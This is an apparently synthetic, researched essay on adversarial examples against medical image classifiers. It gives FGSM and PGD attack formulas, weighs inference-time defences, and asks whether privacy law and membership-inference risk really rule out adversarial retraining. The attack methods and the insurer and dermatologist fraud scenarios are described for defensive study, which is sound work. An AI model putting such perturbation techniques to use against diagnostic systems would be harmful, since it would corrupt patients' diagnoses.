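# Inference-time defences against adversarial examples when privacy makes retraining impractical

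## Adversarial examples and the points at which a model can be defended

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a familiar case, an attacker adds a faint pattern of pixel changes to an image that a classifier labels correctly. A person sees no difference, but the classifier assigns the image to another class, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in the early 2010s, and researchers have since produced it in speech, text and medical scans.

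The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training or retraining the model on adversarial examples made against it. This requires data, but a hospital that runs a diagnostic model may not have the images the developer used and may face legal limits on reusing its own patients' records. It may also have no access to the model's internals. Inference-time defences suit such a hospital because they apply when the finished model is used on new inputs. They act on the input, the way the model is run, or the decision to trust its answer, and leave the trained model unchanged.

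### The perturbation budget

Suppose a model $f_\theta$, with trained weights $\theta$, receives an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example $\hat{x}$ by three conditions:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon$$

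Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $d$ measures the distance between the two images, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance allowed between them. Taken literally, the definition also covers an image that the model already misclassifies, since a perturbation of zero is within budget. Accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked inputs.

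The literature mostly uses two measures of distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A budget of ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ is the most common setting for small colour photographs. A standard image file stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1, so this budget lets the attacker change each stored number by at most 8. A grey pixel at 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a nearly black one at 3 can only range from 0 to 11, because brightness can't be negative. A colour pixel has three such numbers, and the attacker may change all three in every pixel at once.

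Budgets under the two distances are not comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of photographs 32 pixels square, has 3,072 numbers per image. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A typical ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which an attacker could reach by changing one number by half the brightness range or every number by a little over 2/255.

The perturbation budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing in the altered image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. No classifier could recover the original class from such an image, so a test at that budget can't measure how well a defence works.

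In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why changing an image by only a few brightness levels can affect a model's output so much. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. This shift grows with $n$, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

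### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, is that trick applied to a neural network. Training a network relies on a loss $L$, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether brightening it would make the model more wrong or less. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel the full distance allowed:

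$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

An attacker can create an adversarial example with a single gradient computation. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method with a large perturbation budget of 0.25 and raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$, computing a fresh gradient each time:

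$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget, and may restart several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence was experimental rather than a proof, but it made PGD the usual benchmark.

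FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's weights. This is the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A query-only attack changes the input repeatedly and observes how the output responds; one such method, RayS, uses only the predicted label. Attacks can still be effective without the gradient. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) used RayS against a defence with a published accuracy under attack of 79.2%. They measured 66.6%, exactly what the same model scored without the defence.

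Many tables also list transfer attacks as "black-box". The attacker builds a substitute model, runs PGD on it, and submits the resulting examples to the target model, perhaps without having queried the target before. Transfer works because separately trained models tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to harden a network on CIFAR-10. Their results for this single network, at ε = 8/255, show how much depends on these distinctions.

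| Attack | Steps | Model on which the attacker computed gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD | 7 | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD | 7 | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

The same network at the same budget scores anywhere from 45.8% to 86.0%, depending on the attack. Each figure is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best available attack, so the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of robustness. The lowest figure in such a table is the most informative, but even that figure is not useful if the table includes no strong attack.

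### Adversarial training and what it requires

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation within budget that makes the loss largest for each training image. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses small. In practice the developer alternates between the two. For each batch of images, they run PGD against the current weights, replace the images with the attacked versions, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on those.

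The loss in the formula includes the true label $y$, so both the attack and the correction need labelled data, which for a medical model means images with diagnoses attached. The outer minimisation is over $\theta$, so whoever runs it must be able to read and change the weights. The training also takes considerable computation. With seven PGD steps, the setting used for CIFAR-10, every batch needs seven gradient computations before the one that updates the model.

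Adversarial training makes models more robust, but it is still far from a complete defence. In the early experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on FGSM examples cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at larger budgets learn to classify FGSM's rather uniform examples but have no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD held up better but lowered accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for their large CIFAR-10 network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one class for every image. Results have improved since 2017, but the most robust model that Croce and colleagues used as a baseline in 2022 kept 66.6% accuracy at the same budget, which means it still misclassified a third of attacked images.

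### What counts as an inference-time defence

An inference-time defence protects a model while it is in use and leaves its trained weights unchanged. The base model is the deployed model without the defence, and the defence builds a larger system around it. An attacker can target the base model alone (a fixed attack) or the whole system (an adaptive attack), and the same defence can perform very differently against the two.

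The clearest example of an inference-time defence is a filter in front of the model, such as one that slightly blurs the image or rounds its pixel values. It needs no training and would work equally well if the hospital had never seen the model's internals.

A filter can also be a trained network, and here the phrase "without retraining" starts to mislead. Dong and colleagues give the general objective for a pre-processing module $\psi$:

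$$\min_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ L(f_\theta(\psi(x+\delta)), y) + \lambda \, L(f_\theta(\psi(x)), y) \big]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on attacked images, the second penalises wrong answers on clean ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The minimisation changes $\psi$ but not $\theta$, so this defence meets the definition. But it still requires the labels $y$ and adversarial examples, so a defence can leave the model unchanged and still need most of the data that adversarial training needs.

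*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser, a network that removes random noise, in front of a fixed classifier and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of each input. Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser in two ways. The first adds noise to unlabelled clean images and penalises the denoiser for any difference between its output and the original. The second penalises the denoiser when the classifier's prediction on the denoised image differs from its prediction on the clean one, so it needs no separate labels either. This second method requires gradients through the classifier. Where they had no access to the weights, Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with substitute classifiers and found that these also worked with the target classifier. The defence therefore works at inference time without retraining the classifier,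 but someone still has to train the denoiser, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes.

The hardest case is a model that changes as inputs arrive. *Tent* (2020), the standard example, adjusts the model on each batch of unlabelled inputs to make its predictions on them less uncertain (lower in entropy). *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that Tent adjusts only the scale and shift parameters in the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing through the network. These few parameters are trained weights, so Tent falls outside the definition even though it runs entirely at inference time.

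Usage in the literature is looser. *GDA* (2024) describes "test-time adaptation" as updating either the model's weights or the input, and Croce and colleagues likewise group defences that optimise the input with defences that alter the model. The distinction still matters because updating weights requires write access, which a hospital with a sealed commercial product lacks. Updating weights also means that one patient's scan can affect the model's output for the next, and that an attacker who supplies some of the inputs can influence the parameters.

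One method that Croce and colleagues tested is a borderline case. It leaves every weight unchanged but computes small corrections for each input and adds them to the signals between layers. It technically fits the definition, but it needs access to the model's interior, so a hospital that can only send images and read answers could not use it.

### Attacks on medical classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues brought this subject into medicine with *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They built three classifiers from public data, each modelled on a prominent published system: one for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina (fundoscopy), one for collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in magnified photographs of skin (dermoscopy). All three started from an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 network. They attacked the classifiers using PGD with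 20 steps and an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.02, which is about five brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also tried adversarial patches, which are conspicuous but can be computed once and placed on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches made from ordinary images of the target class.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
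| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Each task has two possible answers, so random guessing would score higher than the models did under any of these attacks. The results for transferred attacks warrant some caution because the substitute model had the same architecture as its target, which gives the attacker an advantage. Finlayson and colleagues thought this realistic because most published medical classifiers were built from the same few pretrained networks.

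Much of the paper discusses who would have a motive to use adversarial examples. It imagines an insurer that pays for skin surgery only when an algorithm confirms the diagnosis, and a dermatologist who perturbs borderline images to collect the fee. This scenario draws on a real fraud, which involved no algorithm, in which a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. The paper also describes a drug company perturbing the scans used to measure tumours in a clinical trial, and an insurer perturbing mildly positive retinal images so that it pays for fewer operations. Retinas and X-rays are distinctive enough for software to detect a scan swapped from another patient, but a perturbed image still belongs to the right patient. All of these scenarios were hypothetical, and several assumed a degree of automated payment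 that did not exist in 2018.

The weakness has persisted in later models. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe radiology systems as vulnerable to attacks that radiologists may be unable to see. *No Evidence of Disease*, a paper on software that writes reports from chest CT scans, describes the newer models that handle both images and text as highly susceptible.

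### The record of real attacks

A search up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of an adversarial example used against a clinical system in service. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the search was brief and adversarial images are designed to look normal.

Hospitals are often attacked by means other than adversarial examples. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) calls radiology departments particularly vulnerable targets in a wave of cyberattacks on health care. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* (2026) covers a poll of 551 health-care professionals, in which 24% of organisations reported attacks affecting medical devices within a year. RunSafe, which conducted the poll, is a security vendor with an interest in the result. The article lists delayed imaging, postponed procedures and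 interrupted care as harms, but not manipulated diagnoses.

Fabricated scans are more similar to adversarial examples, but they differ because a fabricated scan has no original that it must stay close to. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes an experiment, rather than a real attack, in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them computer-generated. Only 41% of the radiologists spotted the fakes unprompted, and average accuracy rose to 75% once they knew that fakes were present.

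AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) claims that an intruder at an NHS trust in the East of England spent about six weeks altering chest X-rays on their way to a screening model. The intruder reportedly added an invisible pattern, at most 4/255 per pixel, to between 340 and 400 images so that positive cases would score as negative. The website names no author, trust or vendor, and the search found no confirmation elsewhere. The details also fit together poorly, since the pattern supposedly produced confident negative answers, yet the vendor is said to have noticed the attack because scores had drifted towards the middle of the range. The account cannot count as a documented attack until the trust identifies itself or a regulator confirms the incident.

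## Does privacy rule out retraining?

Papers on inference-time defences usually begin by explaining why someone can't just retrain the model, and privacy is only one of the reasons they give. *DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) makes the privacy case most directly. Privacy concerns can lead a developer to release a trained model but withhold the data that adversarial training would need, such as biometric data. The paper adds that the data may belong to companies and is expensive to prepare.

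Two of the medical papers give reasons other than privacy for avoiding retraining. *MedRDF* (2021), which proposes a voting defence for diagnostic models, calls retraining impractical for models already in service online. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, object that adversarial training requires retraining the model and having representative attacks to train on. Privacy was no obstacle for them, because they used public ultrasound clips from 167 patients. Their model, which outlines thyroid nodules, took 26.4 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Even with seven PGD steps per batch, adversarial training would have taken roughly three and a half hours.

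*Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak and Khatri, 2022) considers models that customers can use only through an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs. The owner keeps the weights secret and may also withhold the training data, for commercial reasons or because it is sensitive. Without the weights, customers could not retrain the model even if they had ideal data.

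Spelled out in full, the privacy argument makes four claims:

1. Adversarial training needs the original training data or similar labelled data, and more of it than ordinary training.
2. The organisation running the model can't lawfully keep or reuse such data.
3. A retrained model may reveal whose records went into it.
4. The ways of retraining without direct access to the data are too costly or work too badly.

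The conclusion needs the claim about data, the claim about workarounds, and at least one of the claims about law and leakage.

### How much data adversarial training needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than one that is merely accurate. They studied an artificial problem with two classes, in which each example is a list of $d$ numbers. The mean of one class is a vector $\theta$ whose entries are around 1 in size, and the mean of the other is $-\theta$. Each entry also has random noise with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise in any single entry is much larger than the difference between the classes, but a classifier that combines all the entries can still tell the classes apart. They showed that a single training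 example is enough to bring this classifier's error down to 1%.

An attacker who can shift every entry by ε changes the picture. The classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, which it estimates by averaging $n$ training examples, and the noise left in each weight is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The genuine signal contributes about $d$ to the classifier's score. By pushing every entry against the sign of its weight, the attacker can take away about $\varepsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, most of it through weights that are little more than noise. The classifier survives only if this loss stays below $d$, which requires

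$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 \sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

This is a sketch, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that roughly this many examples suffice and that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. Below about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any classifier does little better than guessing under attack. Larger inputs require more extra examples. Going from a 32×32 colour image to a 224×224 one multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by seven.

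The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every entry is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 does not, because the rounding undoes any small perturbation. The handwritten digits of MNIST are nearly black and white and behave similarly, but photographs do not. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network reached 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before accuracy under attack did. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, also reports that the amount of extra data needed varies with the distribution, and covers techniques meant to reduce it.

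Schmidt and colleagues did not test medical images. Ultrasound and X-ray images have many shades of grey, so the MNIST exception probably doesn't apply to them. This is an inference from the theory, though, and the formula can't reliably predict how many times more patients would be needed.

Retraining can also rely less on labels than the standard recipe does. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) describes a variant that penalises the model when its output on an attacked image differs from its output on the clean one. Computing this penalty doesn't require a diagnosis. The variant also uses an ordinary loss that requires some labelled images, but a hospital with many unlabelled scans could in principle use them for the penalty.

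The claim about data therefore holds in a weaker form. Adversarial training needs a substantial amount of relevant data, some of it labelled, but it does not require the patient records the developer started with.

### What data-protection law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the reuse of personal data. Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not process it for an incompatible one. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Scientific research can justify longer storage, and it counts as a compatible purpose if the organisation applies suitable safeguards.

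Processing health data needs a further justification, because Article 9 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of care, public-health interests such as the quality and safety of medical devices, and scientific research. The public-health and research exceptions require a basis in EU or national law, and member states may add their own conditions, so the same project can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Whether hardening a commercial product counts as research is also debatable. The GDPR's recitals define research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, but a regulator might not accept an ordinary product update as research.

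In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA applies to health-care providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. A hospital may use identifiable records without the patient's authorisation for its own operations, which include assessing and improving quality. For research, it generally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. It may also share a "limited data set", with some identifiers removed, under a data-use agreement that restricts what the recipient can do with it. HIPAA does not cover de-identified data. To de-identify records, a hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

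De-identification protects privacy less than it seems to. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues point out that someone can rebuild the outline of a patient's face from a magnetic resonance scan and match it to public photographs, even after the hospital has removed the name. They conclude that legal definitions of privacy can fall short of what people would accept for their own data.

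The strictest prohibitions often come from contracts. A data-use agreement may allow the data to be used for only one project and set an end date. HIPAA also requires that a contractor's agreement oblige it to return or destroy identifiable records when the contract ends, if feasible. A developer bound by such terms can't keep the images for possible retraining later.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, should eventually widen access to health data. Its permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms for medical devices. An applicant will need a permit from a public access body, will work on the data inside a secure computing environment, and may take out only non-personal results. Most of these provisions apply from March 2029, so a developer cannot use them in 2026. The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025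 that would make it easier to use personal data in AI development, and an operator should check which text is in force before relying on these rules.

Data-protection law stops some organisations from retraining on some data. But a hospital may well be able to retrain on its scans if it still holds them, has a research basis or a quality-improvement purpose, and follows the safeguards.

### Whether a retrained model reveals its patients

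A model can leak information about its training data without anyone copying the data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to work out whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on, so the simplest method is to submit the record and guess "member" if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, a correct "member" guess reveals the person's diagnosis.

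Song and colleagues suspected that adversarial training would make this worse. It trains the model to give the same answer throughout a region around each training image, which gives each image more influence over the model. They therefore added a second attack that perturbs the record with PGD before checking the model's confidence. A robust model should stay confident around its training images but lose confidence around new ones.

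They trained networks with and without adversarial training on three public datasets and tried both attacks. The inference figures in the table come from whichever attack did better, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Inference accuracy, ordinary training | Inference accuracy, adversarial training | Robust model on attacked training images | Robust model on attacked new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
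| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 99.0% | 77.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 96.9% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 96.1% | 46.6% |

The last two columns explain much of the leak. On CIFAR-10, the robust network resists attacks on nearly every image it trained on but on fewer than half of the images it did not, so resistance is itself a sign that an image was in the training set. Schmidt and colleagues attributed this gap to a shortage of data. A shortage therefore both limits robustness and exposes the records that the developer does have.

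The leak also grows with the strength of the protection. Membership inference was 66.5%, 72.4% and 75.7% accurate against networks trained at perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. When Song and colleagues adversarially perturbed only half of the CIFAR-10 training images, the accuracy was 67.2%. They also removed 60 images, ten at a time, and retrained the networks. Confidence on the removed images changed more in the robust network than in the ordinary one.

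Applying these results to patients requires care. None of the datasets is medical. Yale Face looks like the closest match, but all 38 people in it appear in both the training and the test images, so the attack identified which photographs the network had seen, not whether a person took part. The accuracy figures also give equal weight to members and non-members. If only one in every hundred people the attacker checks were in the training set, and the attack were 75.7% accurate on both groups, about 97 of every 100 "member" verdicts would be wrong.

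That reassurance holds only on average. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) warned that aggregate results can hide badly exposed individuals and proposed a risk score for each record. Moritz Knolle and colleagues applied this approach to medical models in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Hellmich (2026), writing for the Technical University of Munich, reports that their attacks on models built on seven medical datasets failed for a large share of the records but linked some patients to a model with almost complete certainty. Larger models were more vulnerable. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, the datasets included 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays, and patients from under-represented minorities made up a disproportionate share of the most exposed 1%.

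Researchers disagree about how much this threat matters, and sometimes with their own earlier work. Daniel Rückert and Georg Kaissis were senior authors of the *Nature* study, and Rückert called the risk it found intolerable. Both had earlier co-written a paper with Ziller and colleagues that described membership inference as "arguably of very low practical relevance" because the attacker must already hold the record. Such an attacker learns only whether the record was in the training data, but if the model was trained on a narrow group, that may reveal a cancer diagnosis. The attacker may not already know the diagnosis, since an old blood test or scan obtained from a data breach need not show why the hospital ordered it. The attack also requires access to the model and the means to train comparison models on similar data, which a determined insurer or data broker could have but a merely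 curious person would not.

The accounts of the *Nature* study concern medical models in general, and Song and colleagues did not examine medical data. Together, the two studies suggest that adversarial training would raise the risk most for patients who are already exposed, but this is a conjecture.

Leakage is a reason to protect the retrained model, but a weak reason to forbid retraining. The hospital already runs a base model that leaks to some degree. An inference-time defence leaves that leakage roughly unchanged, although a trained purifier may also leak records from its own training data. Leakage from the retrained model could still have serious legal consequences. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, took the view that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.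 A robust model that fails this test would itself be subject to the GDPR, which would complicate sending it to other hospitals.

### Ways round the missing data

The simplest workaround is to move the model to the data. A vendor can send its weights to a hospital that may lawfully use its own scans. The hospital can then run the adversarial training and return the updated weights without any images leaving the hospital. The vendor has to trust the hospital with its product, and the hospital needs staff, graphics processors and a reason to do the work.

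Federated learning extends this to several sites. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model updates to a coordinator, which averages them. In a federated version of adversarial training, each hospital would also generate attacks against its copy, which would add computation at every site. The images stay at each hospital, but Ziller and colleagues note that an attacker can still reconstruct training data from the updates unless the hospitals add further protection, especially differential privacy.

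Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one patient's record. The guarantee is that for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon_p} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Papers usually write both the privacy budget $\varepsilon_p$ and the perturbation budget as ε, but the two are unrelated. A small $\varepsilon_p$ means that the model would have been almost the same without the patient's data, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure of this guarantee. To provide the guarantee, the developer computes the gradient for each image separately, caps its size and adds random noise before updating the weights. This method is compatible with adversarial training, because PGD perturbs each image using only that image and the current weights.

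The noise reduces accuracy. Ziller and colleagues trained classifiers on a large set of radiology images and a smaller set of skin lesion images, and trained other models to outline the liver and its tumours in scans. They scored the classifiers with a correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the outlines, they used the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

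| Task | No privacy protection | $\varepsilon_p$ = 1 | $\varepsilon_p$ = 20 or 32 | $\varepsilon_p$ = a billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images | 71.8 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| Liver outline | 91.6 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| Liver tumour outline | 28.4 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 |

Ziller and colleagues emphasise the last column. A privacy budget of a billion makes the formal guarantee worthless, but in their tests it still stopped a realistic attacker from reconstructing any images, with almost no loss of performance. They therefore argue that omitting differential privacy altogether is negligent. They accept that protecting against membership inference still requires smaller budgets.

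In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found a similar pattern. Performance often stayed acceptable at a privacy budget of about 10, especially for imaging, but often fell substantially at about 1, with the worst losses on small or varied datasets. Few studies checked fairness, but several of those that did found wider performance gaps between patient groups. Under-represented patients, who gain the most from the protection, can therefore also lose the most accuracy.

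These losses come from models trained without adversarial examples. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy and needs more data, so a hospital with a small dataset would face those problems on top of the losses from privacy. Combining private and adversarial training looks more plausible with a large dataset and a moderate privacy budget.

Public data avoids most of these difficulties. Dong and colleagues took a model that links chest X-rays to text and fine-tuned it adversarially on MIMIC, a large research collection of X-rays and reports. They then tested it on three other collections without further training. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with a disease above one without it, so guessing scores 50%. The best of three training methods scored 70.2%, 86.6% and 62.7% on clean images, and 54.1%, 69.4% and 50.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Dong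 and colleagues conclude that the robustness carries over. But they give no figures for an undefended model in this test, and on the hardest collection, which covers 192 diseases, the attacked model barely beat guessing. Public data seems to be a usable substitute where it resembles the hospital's own images, but to offer little for a rare disease or an unusual scanner.

A developer with no suitable images can train on synthetic data instead. *Out of Thin Air* (2023) studies how to train a robust model on images that a generator produces from scratch. Six earlier methods that it compares reached between 54% and 68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between 22% and 28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. Song and colleagues' network, trained on the real data, kept 46.6% accuracy under PGD at the same perturbation budget. The networks and attacks differ, but training on synthetic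 data evidently loses a good deal of robustness. This approach also relies on distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing robust one, so someone must already have done adversarial training with real data.

Public data and training at the hospital are often feasible, so the claim that every workaround fails is too strong. For strict differential privacy on a small dataset, and for synthetic data alone, the drawbacks currently seem to outweigh the benefits.

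### What retraining would gain

If adversarial training did little for medical models, losing access to it would hardly matter. The measured benefits range from large to negligible.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) tested adversarial retraining against universal perturbations in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the model on most images, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it. They made ten patterns against a classifier, added them to half of the training images, and trained the classifier for five more passes through the data. They repeated this five times, making a new pattern against the updated model after each round. The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted class the pattern changes.

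| Task | Training images | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal cross-sections, 4 classes | 7,840 | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 1,800 | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 7,000 | 92.2% | 82.1% |

The chest X-ray model's fooling rate of near 50% after retraining is worse than it looks, because the model labelled most attacked images normal. With two equally common classes, giving almost every attacked image the same answer produces about that rate. Retraining worked better against patterns designed to force one particular diagnosis, which had succeeded about 95% of the time. On retinal images and X-rays, their success rate fell to the level expected with no attack. On skin lesions, it fell to about 30%, compared with an expected 10%. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The training procedure was fairly weak because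 it used only ten patterns per round, so PGD-based training might have achieved more.

Dong and colleagues ran a broader comparison using PGD-based methods at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained a large and a small network to grade diabetic eye disease and to classify skin lesions. The table shows the best of their five training variants, attacked with AutoAttack.

| Task and network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
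|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, large | 63.7% | 0.0% | 61.2% | 43.9% |
| Retina, small | 48.5% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 27.5% |
| Skin, large | 69.6% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 34.7% |
| Skin, small | 57.3% | 0.0% | 53.7% | 27.3% |

The networks went from misclassifying every attacked image to classifying between a quarter and nearly half of them correctly, but lost 2 to 5 points of accuracy on clean images. One variant is the best in all four rows, but the choice of method matters more than is apparent from them. On a third network of intermediate size, that variant classified only 1.7% of attacked retinal images correctly, while another classified 36.7% correctly.

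Some apparent robustness may also come from models whose output depends little on the image. When Dong and colleagues reduced the retinal task to two classes, one adversarially trained network scored 55.0% on clean images and 49.2% under attack, while the ordinary network scored 71.3% on clean images. A model that always gave the same answer could score about as well as the adversarially trained network, and an attack would not lower its accuracy.

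On chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, adversarial training left clean AUC almost unchanged, at 71.4% against 71.0%. Under PGD, it raised AUC from 23.3% to 67.1% at 1/255, which is nearly a full recovery, but only from 11.7% to 35.5% at 8/255, which is still worse than guessing. It worked better on outlining tasks. For skin lesions at 8/255, it raised the Dice score under attack from 0.14 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the clean score fell only from 0.88 to 0.87.

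An operator who can't retrain therefore loses valuable protection, particularly against small perturbations and in outlining tasks, but even a retrained model could not be trusted under attack.

### Who is actually unable to retrain

A hospital that uses a vendor's diagnostic model can't retrain it because the vendor holds the weights. This is true even if data-protection law allows the hospital to train on its scans and its radiologists' reports can supply many of the labels. The vendor could retrain the model on public images, or arrange for the hospital to do so, although a changed medical device may need new regulatory approval. Retraining is difficult for the vendor but usually lawful, and privacy is a secondary obstacle for both the vendor and the hospital.

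The privacy argument is strongest for a vendor whose data licence has ended. It may have had to delete the images, and it has no right to train on any copies it kept. It can still retrain if it negotiates a new licence, uses a public collection or asks the original hospital to run the training. Each of these takes time, and none helps much if the disease is rare and the old dataset was the only good one. However, the vendor could have avoided the problem by using adversarial training while it still had the data, so losing the data doesn't explain why it released an unprotected model.

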